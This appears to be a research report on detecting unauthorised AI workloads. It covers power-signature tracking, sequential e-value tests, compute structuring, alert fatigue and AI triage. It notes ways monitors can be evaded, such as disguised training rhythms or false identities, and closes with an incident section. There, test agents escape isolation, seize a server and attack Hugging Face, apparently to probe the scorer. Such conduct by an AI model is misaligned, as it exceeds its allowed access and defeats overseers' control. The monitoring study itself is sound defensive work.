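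The catalogue also has to be updated when approved software changes. An earlier catalogue reported traces of a GitHub coding agent on one researcher's computer. The agent wasn't installed, but a different GitHub tool had started using the same folder.

The program can miss agents too. Some AI services share their network addresses with unrelated websites, and the program can identify these services only while Windows has the name lookup cached, which was at most about five minutes in the tests. An hourly scan will usually miss an agent that keeps one such connection open. In 40 scans for an agent that connected only intermittently, the program found it 15 times. It also missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary.

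An approved agent that exceeds its instructions would pass this check, because its name is on the list. Each false alarm interrupts an employee with a notice they must acknowledge. In a company with 10,000 computers and eight scans per working day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per scan would produce about 80 unnecessary notices a day. Canale and Soulis recommend first running the program silently on a pilot group, to measure the real rate before anyone receives a notice.

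## Simulated data centres and evidence collected over time

A monitor that checks the same site repeatedly can avoid many false alarms by raising an alarm only once the combined results are convincing. Kimpson and colleagues tested this approach in their study of facility power, using simulated readings because they had none from real facilities.

### The rhythm of a training run

A large training run repeats the same cycle about once a second. Its GPUs first calculate how to adjust the model's weights, which takes a lot of power. They then exchange their results, and power draw falls by about 30% until the next cycle begins. Servers running inference add and remove users' requests at every step, so their power draw fluctuates irregularly.

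In the simulated facility, one large job accounts for 90% of the peak power available for AI. That job is inference in the legitimate version and hidden training in the other. In both versions, four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs, which adapt existing models, share the remaining 10% and count as legitimate.

The rhythm of a real run drifts, because every GPU has to wait for the slowest one. An overheating chip or a congested network link can change the pace of the whole run for hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a tracker that can follow a changing frequency. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In each frame, it measures the strength of the power fluctuations at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. The contrast of a frequency is the logarithm of its strength relative to the frame's median. The tracker then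 chooses one frequency per frame to make this score as high as possible:

score = (sum of the 36 contrasts − total frequency steps between frames) / 36

The subtraction lowers the score of paths that jump between distant frequencies. A drifting rhythm still scores well because the path can follow it, but random fluctuations usually score poorly because they rarely line up for five minutes.

The researchers set the cut-off so that 1% of legitimate five-minute windows exceeded it. The tracker detected every training window when the drift was moderate and 96% at the largest drift they tried. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency detected 98% of training windows when there was no drift, but only 23% at a drift where the tracker still detected all of them. Each result comes from 200 training windows and 200 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate windows, the true false-positive rate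 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%.

The meter also has to be fast enough to register the rhythm. Detection fell to about a third when the meter took one reading per second instead of at least two, or when each reading averaged the power over a full second.

These error rates are close to the reference detector's, so if one facility in 1,000 were hiding a training run, a single five-minute check of each would also have a precision of about 9%.

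### From five-minute windows to a full day

A facility that trains all day provides 288 windows of evidence. To combine them, Kimpson and colleagues first convert each window's score into a p-value, the probability that a legitimate window would score at least as high. They estimate it from 5,000 simulated legitimate windows:

*p* = (1 + number of legitimate windows scoring at least as high) / 5,001

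They then convert the p-value into an e-value:

*e* = 1/(2√*p*)

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains an e-value as the payout from a bet against the claim that nothing is wrong. The bettor pays one unit for a ticket, which returns one unit or less on average if the claim is true. Someone who keeps making money from such bets has evidence that the claim is false.

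*E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) describes a family of such bets that includes this conversion rule. The rule is fair because p-values from legitimate workloads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of 1/(2√*p*) over that range is 1.

| p-value of the window | e-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 1/5,001 (the smallest possible) | 35.4 |

The test starts at 1, multiplies by the e-value of each new window, and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. The smallest possible p-value gives an e-value of 35.4, so a single window can never raise an alarm on its own. Two such windows are enough, since 35.4 × 35.4 is about 1,250, and so are five windows with a p-value of 0.01.

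Ville's inequality, which *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) also uses, limits the chance of a false alarm. If nothing is wrong, the probability that the product ever reaches a threshold *c* is at most 1/*c*. With a threshold of 1,000, a legitimate facility has at most a 0.1% chance of ever triggering the test, even if the inspector checks the product after every window.

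An inspector who simply counts flagged windows doesn't have that freedom. If windows are independent, fewer than one legitimate day in 1,000 has ten or more flags, so an inspector could investigate any facility that reaches ten. But this calculation assumes that the inspector checks the count only once, at a time chosen in advance. Someone who compared the running count with a new limit every five minutes would have many more chances to find a count above the limit. Kimpson and colleagues tried a counting rule of this kind, and it found fewer hidden runs than the product of e-values did.

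If an inspector monitored 1,000 legitimate facilities for a day, judging each window separately would produce about 2,880 false flags. The accumulated test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated legitimate days, which implies one or two among the 1,000 facilities. If one more facility trained openly all day, the accumulated test would almost certainly flag it, and about 40% of the test's alarms would be correct. With separate windows, the share of correct flags would remain at 9%. Disguise slows the growth of the product, and under the most effective disguise in the study, the product would not grow on average for about one run in eight.

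### Errors that repeat

The 0.1% limit holds only if each bet is fair given the results of the earlier ones. Independent windows meet this condition, but windows from a legitimate job with a steady rhythm don't, because a high score in one makes a high score in the next more likely.

Suppose 1% of legitimate facilities run a job that exceeds the cut-off in every window, and the others never exceed it. The false-positive rate across all 1,000 facilities stays at 1% per window, so there are still 2,880 false flags a day. But those flags now all come from ten facilities, and the product at each one passes 1,000 within 25 minutes. The accumulated test therefore raises ten false alarms instead of one or two. With one rogue facility, the test's precision is 9%, the same as after a single check.

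Vovk and Wang show that averaging e-values is valid however they depend on one another, which is not true of multiplying them. Averaging would keep the limit intact here, but the test would never detect anything, because no e-value in it exceeds 35.4 and so their average can never reach 1,000.

Kimpson and colleagues found several harmless loads that could cause repeated errors. They built three classifiers that separated simulated training from simulated inference perfectly, then set each one's false-positive rate to 1% on ordinary inference. All three labelled at least 97% of the recordings of the following loads as training:

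- inference with requests arriving in regular pulses
- a power controller cycling every 2.5 seconds
- a non-AI program with a cycle shaped like training
- a program that calculates weight adjustments but doesn't apply them
- a program that performs full training steps and discards the results

A better classifier would have the same problem. If two loads produce the same power readings, any detector that uses only those readings must flag them equally often.

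Some of these rhythms occur in practice. The power-management system of an A100 GPU produced a cycle that repeated about 0.3 to 0.45 times a second whenever the GPU's load varied. At a large site, the cycles of separate GPUs should partly cancel, while the power use of GPUs in a training run rises and falls together. Ordinary AI work may be a bigger problem. The researchers suggest that servers dedicated to processing prompts, or large batches of offline inference such as model evaluations, could show a cycle like that of training. They have no figures on how many legitimate facilities run such loads. If the share of facilities running them rose as companies built more specialised inference sites, the accumulated test would produce more false alarms per facility and would also be applied to more facilities.

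An inspector could list each facility's harmless rhythms and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with noise from their instruments. Identifying these rhythms requires access to the facility's hardware, and the inspector would also miss any training whose rhythm matches one on the list.

Simulated data make the false-alarm rate especially uncertain. The training half of the simulation follows a model that Ko and Zhu based on published power measurements but could not check against whole-facility readings, which are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference half themselves and have not compared it with measured power. The three false alarms in 2,000 days therefore measure how often their simulated inference resembles training.

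A real inspector would have to replace the 5,000 simulated windows with recordings of legitimate work, and collecting that many from one facility would take more than 17 days. As with the declaration check, someone would have to be sure that no hidden training was running during the recording.

### Monitoring for months

In the study, training ran for the whole day that the test covered. A permanent monitor is more likely to watch legitimate work for weeks before a rogue workload starts, and the product shrinks during that time. Similarly, a bettor who stakes everything on each fair bet usually loses, because the bets break even on average only through rare large wins that offset many small losses. With this rule, a typical legitimate window multiplies the product by about 0.82, which brings it down to around 10^−24 after one legitimate day.

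Vovk and colleagues describe the resulting delay as the time needed to recover lost capital. Resetting the product to 1 every morning would limit the loss, but it would also give each legitimate facility a new 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day. If the days were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 31%.

Change-detection methods avoid the loss by allowing for a start at any time. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", updates its value after each window:

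new value = *e* × max(previous value, 1)

The next bet starts with at least one unit, however badly the earlier bets went. The related Shiryaev–Roberts method adds up the products from every possible starting time instead of keeping the largest. Vovk and colleagues report that with either method and a threshold of *c*, the average time to a false alarm is at least *c* observations. If each observation is a five-minute window, a threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average of only three and a half days. The threshold has to be 288,000 to guarantee an average of at least 1,000 days. Even then, 1,000 legitimate facilities could produce a false alarm every day for as long as the monitoring lasted.

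No method can have both a finite average time to a false alarm and a small limit on the chance of ever raising one. As Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) explain in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, a finite average wait means that a false alarm is certain to come eventually, so a method with a 99.9% chance of never raising one has an infinite average wait.

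They also show how to keep the lifetime limit without such long delays. Their method divides the initial unit among all possible starting times, with smaller shares for later ones, and starts betting each share only at its starting time. A late change is then detected much sooner, because some of the money has not yet been lost. In their simulations, the method detected the latest changes about 350 times faster than a single running product did.

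The table applies these methods to the e-values from the power study. It assumes that every window of training has a p-value of 0.01 and that the legitimate period before the training was typical. The running product and the divided stake have thresholds of 1,000, and CUSUM has a threshold of 288,000. The *k*th window's share of the divided stake is proportional to 1/*k*^1.1, as in one of the simulations by Bhattacharyya and Ramdas.

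| Legitimate period before training starts | Delay with one running product | Delay with a divided stake | Delay with CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 minutes | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
| One day | 3.3 hours | 50 minutes | 40 minutes |
| One week | 21 hours | 55 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 30 days | 3.6 days | 60 minutes | 40 minutes |

The divided stake takes only 20 minutes longer than CUSUM after a month and has at most a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, but that limit covers only the first alarm. Once an investigator has cleared a facility, the monitor has to start again, with a new 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The limit also holds only if the legitimate windows used for comparison stay representative for as long as the monitor runs, and a software update could change the facility's power draw after a few weeks.

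In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) extend change detection to data that are neither independent nor identically distributed. In one example, they looked for an improvement in a basketball team's results. They assumed that its average points difference had been no better than −1 and that no game's difference would exceed 80 points. They didn't need to assume that the games were independent or specify how the scores varied. A data-centre monitor could use the same approach if someone could state a reliable limit on the average score of legitimate windows, given everything seen before them. Inference with a steady rhythm would still cause false alarms, because it would exceed a limit based on ordinary inference.

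### Many facilities at once

An inspector who monitors many facilities must also decide which ones to report. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that a monitor with a finite average time to a false alarm will eventually raise one, even if no facility ever has a rogue workload. A report made at that moment would list only innocent facilities. A higher threshold would delay the report without making it more accurate.

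They limit the expected share of false reports in proportion to how long the monitoring is expected to last. Suppose the inspector accepts an expected 10% share of false reports when a report comes after 30 days on average. Thirty days contain 8,640 windows, so the limit is 0.1/8,640, or about 0.000012 per window. If no facility is rogue, this limit guarantees that the first false report from the whole group takes at least 300 days on average.

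One of their methods also requires less evidence from each facility when several show signs of a change, which could help find an escaped model that is training at several sites. The guarantee holds only if the evidence from each facility remains valid when the inspector can also see the evidence from all the others. An update that changed the power draw of inference everywhere could violate that condition and cause many false reports at once.

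### Larger units and linked accounts

Judging a whole facility at once takes far fewer tests, but a small workload is harder to detect in the facility's total. The next table shows this trade-off in the reference fleet, assuming that each unit has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per day and that the 100 rogue GPUs are working together.

| Unit of judgement | Units in the fleet | False alarms a day | Rogue share of an affected unit |
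|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 100,000 | 100 | 100% |
| A group of 1,000 GPUs | 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| The whole fleet | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Groups of 1,000 look like a good compromise, but only if all the rogue GPUs are in the same group. If they were spread evenly across the fleet, they would make up 0.1% of every group.

The facility-power study doesn't show that the tracker could find such small shares. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the hidden run to as little as 20% of the facility's AI power and still detected it every time. But other training and fine-tuning runs used the rest of that power, so they didn't test whether the tracker could find a small run among a lot of inference. Their legitimate facility also contains four training runs that each use just over 1% of AI power, equivalent to about 1,250 GPUs in the reference fleet, so an unapproved run of that size would look like another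 legitimate one.

A monitor can also combine evidence across customer accounts. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) considers a developer who splits a large training run into pieces below the reporting threshold and runs them through different accounts or cloud providers. The term "compute structuring" comes from finance, where structuring means splitting payments to avoid reporting rules.

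Their method first marks a job as possible training if it has a large total number of operations, a high speed or a fast connection between machines. They suggest a threshold of 10^24 total operations, a hundredth of the legal reporting threshold in their example. The method then adds up each customer's marked jobs that ran one after another, as well as simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data. If the combined total or speed is high enough, the customer needs an inspection. A hundred jobs of 10^24 operations would together reach the 10^26 reporting threshold.

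Seferis and Fist argue that this method would work, but they don't test it on real or simulated jobs, so it has no measured false-positive rate. They accept more false alarms because they expect only a few companies to be able to afford the largest training runs. However, the method counts how many operations the chips could theoretically have performed, so large inference services would also trigger it. A customer running only inference on 10,000 A100s would reach 10^26 operations in about a year. As legitimate AI services grow, more customers will pass that total without training anything.

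The method also relies on providers knowing which accounts belong to the same customer. An AI system that obtained accounts under several false identities would look like several unrelated customers. An inspector could search for links in payment details or network traffic, but each comparison can produce a false match. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, so a rule that wrongly links one unrelated pair in 100,000 would create about 500 false links. Comparing only the 100 most suspicious accounts would leave 4,950 pairs and probably no false links, but if a workload were split into unremarkable pieces, the accounts running it might not be among those 100.

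## Field studies of alarm volume and alert fatigue

Someone has to investigate each alarm before an operator can act on it. If each check takes 20 minutes, one person can complete 24 in an eight-hour shift, so the reference fleet's 1,098 alarms require about 46 shifts. If the fleet grows tenfold and still contains 100 rogue GPUs, there are 10,098 alarms, which require about 421 shifts. The detector flags 99 rogue GPUs in both cases, so the investigation time per rogue GPU found rises from under four hours to 34.

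These totals assume that investigators work equally well no matter how many alarms they receive or how few are real. Studies of security analysts, nurses and radiologists give reason to doubt this.

### When alarms arrive faster than people can check them

A team can fall behind even if it has enough capacity on average, because alarms arrive unevenly and some take longer to check than others. Queueing theory has a simple formula for a single investigator. Suppose alarms arrive at random, checks take *s* minutes on average (with many short ones and a few long ones, following an exponential distribution), and the work fills a share *u* of the investigator's time. The average time from an alarm to a verdict is then

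*s* / (1 − *u*)

| Share of the investigator's time filled | Average working time from alarm to verdict |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 90% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 95% | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 99% | 33 hours 20 minutes |

If a manager staffs a team so that nobody is ever idle, delays will be long. Several investigators who share one queue get through it faster, even when each is busy for the same share of the time, because one slow check doesn't hold up everything behind it.

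Once alarms arrive faster than the team can check them, the average delay keeps growing. Suppose the detector's daily sweep of the reference fleet produces 1,098 new alarms, and 40 investigators can check 960 a day. The backlog grows by 138 a day. After 30 days it contains 4,140 alarms, and a team that checks them in the order they arrived needs more than four days to reach a new one.

The team could skip the alarms it doesn't have time to check. The 46 investigators who were enough for the original fleet could check only 1,104 of the 10,098 alarms from a fleet ten times the size. If they chose alarms at random, they would find about 11 of the 100 rogue GPUs, even though the detector had flagged 99. They would probably find more by starting with the highest-scoring alarms, which has the same effect as a stricter cut-off.

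Investigators could also spend less time on each alarm. Suppose only 23 investigators cover the reference fleet. With 20-minute checks that never miss, they get through half the alarms and find about 50 rogue GPUs. With ten-minute checks, they get through all the alarms, and if those checks detect 80% of rogue workloads, they find 79. The shorter checks find more rogue GPUs here as long as they detect more than half of what full checks would.

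### How security analysts define a false alarm

A security operations centre is a team that monitors an organisation's computers for attacks. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. Twelve agreed that the number of alerts was overwhelming and four disagreed. One participant said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was an actual threat, while another said 50 in 200. The reference detector's precision of 9% in the original fleet and about 1% in the tenfold one is therefore not unusual by these people's standards. The researchers recruited this small sample through senior managers, so it may not be typical of the profession.

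The paper's title comes from an interviewee who said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of these were what another interviewee called "benign triggers", where the rule correctly detects what it was written to find, but the activity has a legitimate reason. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java goes off constantly at companies that still use them.

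A false alarm in the narrower sense happens when a rule matches something other than the activity it is meant to detect. One centre had a rule that looked for the words "drop table" to detect a type of database attack. It also went off whenever a customer sold a piece of furniture with that name, and the analysts couldn't turn it off because they still needed to detect the attack.

This distinction may explain why studies disagree. Alahmadi and colleagues cite earlier research in which analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. Analysts who count benign triggers as correct alarms will report few false positives, though benign triggers may take up just as much of their time.

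A classifier that flags an approved training run has also produced a benign trigger. The investigator can dismiss the alarm only after learning that the run was approved, and that information often doesn't reach them. One analyst described investigating a surge of unusual network traffic that came from a newly installed security tool. Nobody had told the analysts about the tool, and the networking team at the next desks didn't know about it either. An AI company that launches new kinds of jobs every week would have to keep its monitoring team much better informed.

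When alert volumes are larger, centres depend heavily on software to reduce the number of alerts before anyone reads them. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million network alerts that one centre recorded over four years, about 79,000 a day. At 20 minutes each, checking them all would take about 3,300 eight-hour shifts every day.

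### Overload and learned distrust

Much of the other evidence comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's readings leave a set range. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (2021) cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of monitor alarms were false and nurses in intensive care had to respond to 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. But *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (2024) cites a study that classified 70.8% of alarms as valid and 15.3% as false. These results probably differ partly because the studies define false alarms differently, as they do for security analysts. If a patient's oxygen drops but returns to normal within seconds, for example, the alarm is valid but the nurse has nothing to do.

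Nurses often respond poorly to this many alarms. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021), intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms, meaning they checked the alarm and dealt with its cause or told a doctor. They silenced, ignored, deactivated or were slow to answer the rest. The share answered effectively rose to 46.9% after the hospital introduced an alarm management manual. These figures don't show how often nurses missed an emergency, because the nurses may have recognised many of the alarms they ignored as harmless.

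*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerting and found mainly negative effects in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Some staff ignored alarms, including ones that could mean a patient was deteriorating, and some deliberately turned them off. The 14 positive results suggest that alerts can help under the right conditions.

The term "alert fatigue" covers at least two problems. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish cognitive overload from desensitisation. Overload comes from the amount and complexity of the work and the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones. Desensitisation comes from seeing the same alert repeatedly.

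Learned distrust resembles desensitisation, but it involves a judgement about the alarm's reliability. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one participant said that the record system's alerts were not effective, so staff didn't rely on them and felt no fatigue. That hospital would score well on a fatigue questionnaire, although its alerts had stopped working as warnings.

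The same thing may have happened at the American retailer Target in 2013. A newly installed detection tool flagged the software that attackers were using to steal customers' card details. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action, perhaps because it was sceptical of the tool. Target's security staff had also disabled a feature that would have deleted the malicious file automatically, a common choice in centres where false positives have made people wary of automated responses.

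Some distrust of alarms is reasonable. An investigator in the tenfold fleet who assumed every alarm was harmless would be right 99% of the time. Checking them all may still be worthwhile for the operator, but the investigator does all the needless checks and may never find out about a miss. Some centres also judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissals.

A manager can tell overload from distrust by looking at when responses get worse. Overloaded investigators should do better on quiet days or after new staff join. Investigators who distrust an unreliable type of alarm will keep dismissing it even when they have time to check it, while taking other types seriously. Hiring would reduce overload but do little for distrust, which requires making that alarm more precise or showing investigators the evidence behind it. Randomly discarding half the alarms would also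 reduce overload, but the remaining alarms would be just as likely to be false.

### Missing what rarely appears

Even people with enough time and no reason to distrust an alarm tend to miss things that rarely occur. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had 12 people search for targets in images of simulated baggage. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that trained screeners also miss rare targets, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*.

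The best evidence from real work comes from breast-cancer screening. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms from 50 women with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, too little for the 14 radiologists to notice. They missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later examined all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

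The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers, because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, since the radiologists would have had more reason to be careful with patients who seemed real.

The rate that matters to an investigator is the detector's precision, the share of flagged GPUs that are actually rogue. An investigator would encounter roughly two rogue GPUs per shift at the reference fleet's 9% precision, and one every four shifts at the tenfold fleet's 1%. If investigators then missed 30% of rogue GPUs, as the radiologists did at 1% prevalence, they would find 69 of the 99 that the detector flagged, compared with 87 at the laboratory session's 12% miss rate. Reading a job's logs is very different from examining an X-ray, so these numbers only illustrate how large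 the loss could be.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, searchers could still tell them from other items about as well, but they required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that journals published the most striking results and that the true average shift is smaller. Few of the studies tested target rates below 1%.

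Investigators may therefore tighten the cut-off without anyone deciding that they should. If the operator set the detector to accept many false alarms because misses are so harmful, the investigators undo part of that choice. Hiring more investigators wouldn't help, because the share of alarms that are real would stay the same.

Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when searchers learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because nearly every result confirmed that nothing was there. An investigator who closes one harmless alarm after another receives similar feedback. But withholding feedback could lead investigators to make more false accusations. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they began to include more borderline items as clear examples became rare.

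The effect may be much stronger for very rare targets. In baggage-screening game data described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the paper on this study, reports that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. The reference fleet's base rate is 0.1%, so anyone inspecting every GPU without a detector would be looking for targets about as rare as the items players usually missed. Most alarms from a detector with 9% precision are false, but real targets are common enough among them to avoid this problem.

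Players of the game regularly saw illegal items but still missed the rarest types. Likewise, investigators who often find unapproved jobs launched by staff may overlook the first escaped copy of a model.

### Planting known cases

Adding known targets to normal work can counter the rarity effect. Airport screening systems already project images of guns or explosives into real bags and tell screeners when they have found one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the 250 real displays. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, and pointing it out afterwards, improved detection in the real displays without a noticeable increase in false alarms.

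Other remedies have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues report that the effect persisted when researchers made searchers wait before answering, and when an eye tracker showed them which parts of the display they hadn't examined. Having two people search gave mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts by Wolfe's group. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and those also raised false alarms. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planting targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

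The planted targets also have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had people search for the letters T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted displays. Planted examples of hidden training might therefore do little to help investigators recognise an escaped model that only performs inference. A realistic example of such a case would be hard to plant because nobody knows exactly what it would look like.

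In the tenfold fleet, raising the share of real or planted cases from 1% to 10% of alarms would take about 1,010 planted cases. Checking them would add 42 shifts, a tenth of the existing workload. If this led investigators to find 18 more rogue GPUs, based on the difference between the radiologists' two miss rates, each would take about 19 hours of work, less than the 34 hours per rogue GPU that the monitoring already requires. The planted cases would also show what share of cases investigators miss, which can't be learned from the ordinary alarm record.

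### Using AI systems to triage alarms

An AI system could read the alarms and pass only the most suspicious ones to people. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) covers 87 core studies of this idea and divides the work into four stages: filtering alerts, ranking them by priority, connecting related ones, and using generative AI to add context.

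Such a system can be useful even if it makes mistakes, because the people it would replace make them too. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 employees of a security operations centre assessed real alarms from their own workplace. They judged 83% of cases correctly but could rarely give a correct justification.

The base rate limits the reliability of investigators' verdicts as well as the detector's. Suppose investigators in the reference fleet correctly judged 83% of true alarms and 83% of false ones. They would confirm 82 of the 99 rogue GPUs but also judge 170 legitimate ones to be rogue, so about a third of their rogue verdicts would be correct. In the tenfold fleet, they would still confirm 82 but would misjudge about 1,700 legitimate ones, and fewer than 5% of their rogue verdicts would be correct.

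The next table applies three hypothetical AI triage systems to the tenfold fleet's alarms. People spend 20 minutes checking each alarm that a system passes on.

| Triage system | True alarms passed on | False alarms passed on | Shifts needed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 9,999 | 421 | 1% |
| Keeps 95% of true alarms, dismisses 90% of false ones | 94 | 1,000 | 46 | 9% |
| Keeps 80%, dismisses 99% | 79 | 100 | 7.5 | 44% |
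| Keeps 50%, dismisses 99.9% | 50 | 10 | 2.5 | 83% |

The system in the second row returns the workload to that of the original fleet but misses five rogue GPUs. This would be a large improvement, and it should also reduce distrust and the rarity effect because the remaining alarms are more often correct. The system in the last row has the highest precision and saves the most labour, so it would rank first in a test that reported only the time saved, but it dismisses half the rogue GPUs that the detector found.

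Accuracy would be an equally bad measure. A system that dismissed every alarm would be correct on 91% of alarms in the reference fleet and 99% in the tenfold fleet. The security staff did worse and were correct on 83% of theirs. A useful trial has to report the share of true alarms that the system dismisses, and this requires knowing which alarms were true.

It is hard to find that out by checking dismissed alarms. The system in the second row dismisses about 9,000 alarms, five of them true. If auditors rechecked 300 at random, which would take 12.5 shifts, they would have only about a 15% chance of finding any of the five. The base-rate problem now applies to the alarms that people no longer see. Planted cases are again more efficient. If the system forwarded all of 59 independent planted alarms to reviewers, its operator could be 95% confident that it forwards at least 95% of alarms of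 that kind.

Outsiders may have trouble checking such results. In *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on AI in security operations and found that it relied too much on proprietary data. Without the data, other researchers can't recount the missed cases or work out how a system would perform at a different base rate.

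How much triage helps also depends on the data available to the system. If it uses the same telemetry as the detector, it may repeat the detector's mistakes. Access to records of approvals, recent software changes and earlier investigations would let it clear many benign triggers that now take up an analyst's time. But a rogue agent inside an approved account could give its job a description that a language model would classify as routine.

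AI developers that monitor their own agents could publish how many actions they flagged and how many cases they confirmed, but those two numbers would give only the monitor's precision. If a developer reported 10,000 flags and 50 confirmed cases, readers would know that 0.5% of the flags were correct, but not whether the monitor had missed five other cases or 500. To interpret the figures, they would also need to know how many sessions the monitor covered, whether people or another model reviewed the flags, and how many planted cases the monitor missed.

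## Incident reports and what first revealed unauthorised AI activity

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests the companies had approved. A team training an agent on Alibaba Cloud had reported a different kind of unauthorised activity in 2025. These accounts show what first alerted people and whether anyone had missed or dismissed an earlier alarm.

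### An alarm that responders cleared

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but it intended the agents to work in isolation, without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

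OpenAI had approved the test and the computing it used, but not the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and announced on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, that it had caught and contained an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell which model was behind them.

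OpenAI described its side of the incident in a technical report in August. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving identities and permissions on OpenAI's research network. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, which connected the two investigations.

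OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and discovered that agents were communicating through a shared software server, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had made that server unavailable, another alert led responders to evidence that agents had taken administrator control of it. Responders rebuilt the server with tighter restrictions and testing resumed on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

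The June alert was correct, and responders traced it to the right test two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but they judged the activity acceptable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on warning signs, but "missed" is inaccurate for this alert. It probably looked like a benign trigger, because ExploitGym agents are expected to attack software. A more precise detector would have raised the same alarm, and responders might well have made the same decision. OpenAI's report does not attribute the decision to alert fatigue, though it acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

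OpenAI has since expanded its use of monitors that check a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is about recall on one known incident, and the monitor's usefulness also depends on how often it flags ordinary research.

The new response rules make false alarms more disruptive. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. If one responder handles these alerts, and checks average 20 minutes and fill half the responder's time, as in the earlier queueing example, about 47% of alerts would still be unresolved after 30 minutes. The activity behind them would be paused even if nearly all of the alerts were false, and each false one would stop legitimate work.

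### Incidents found in old records

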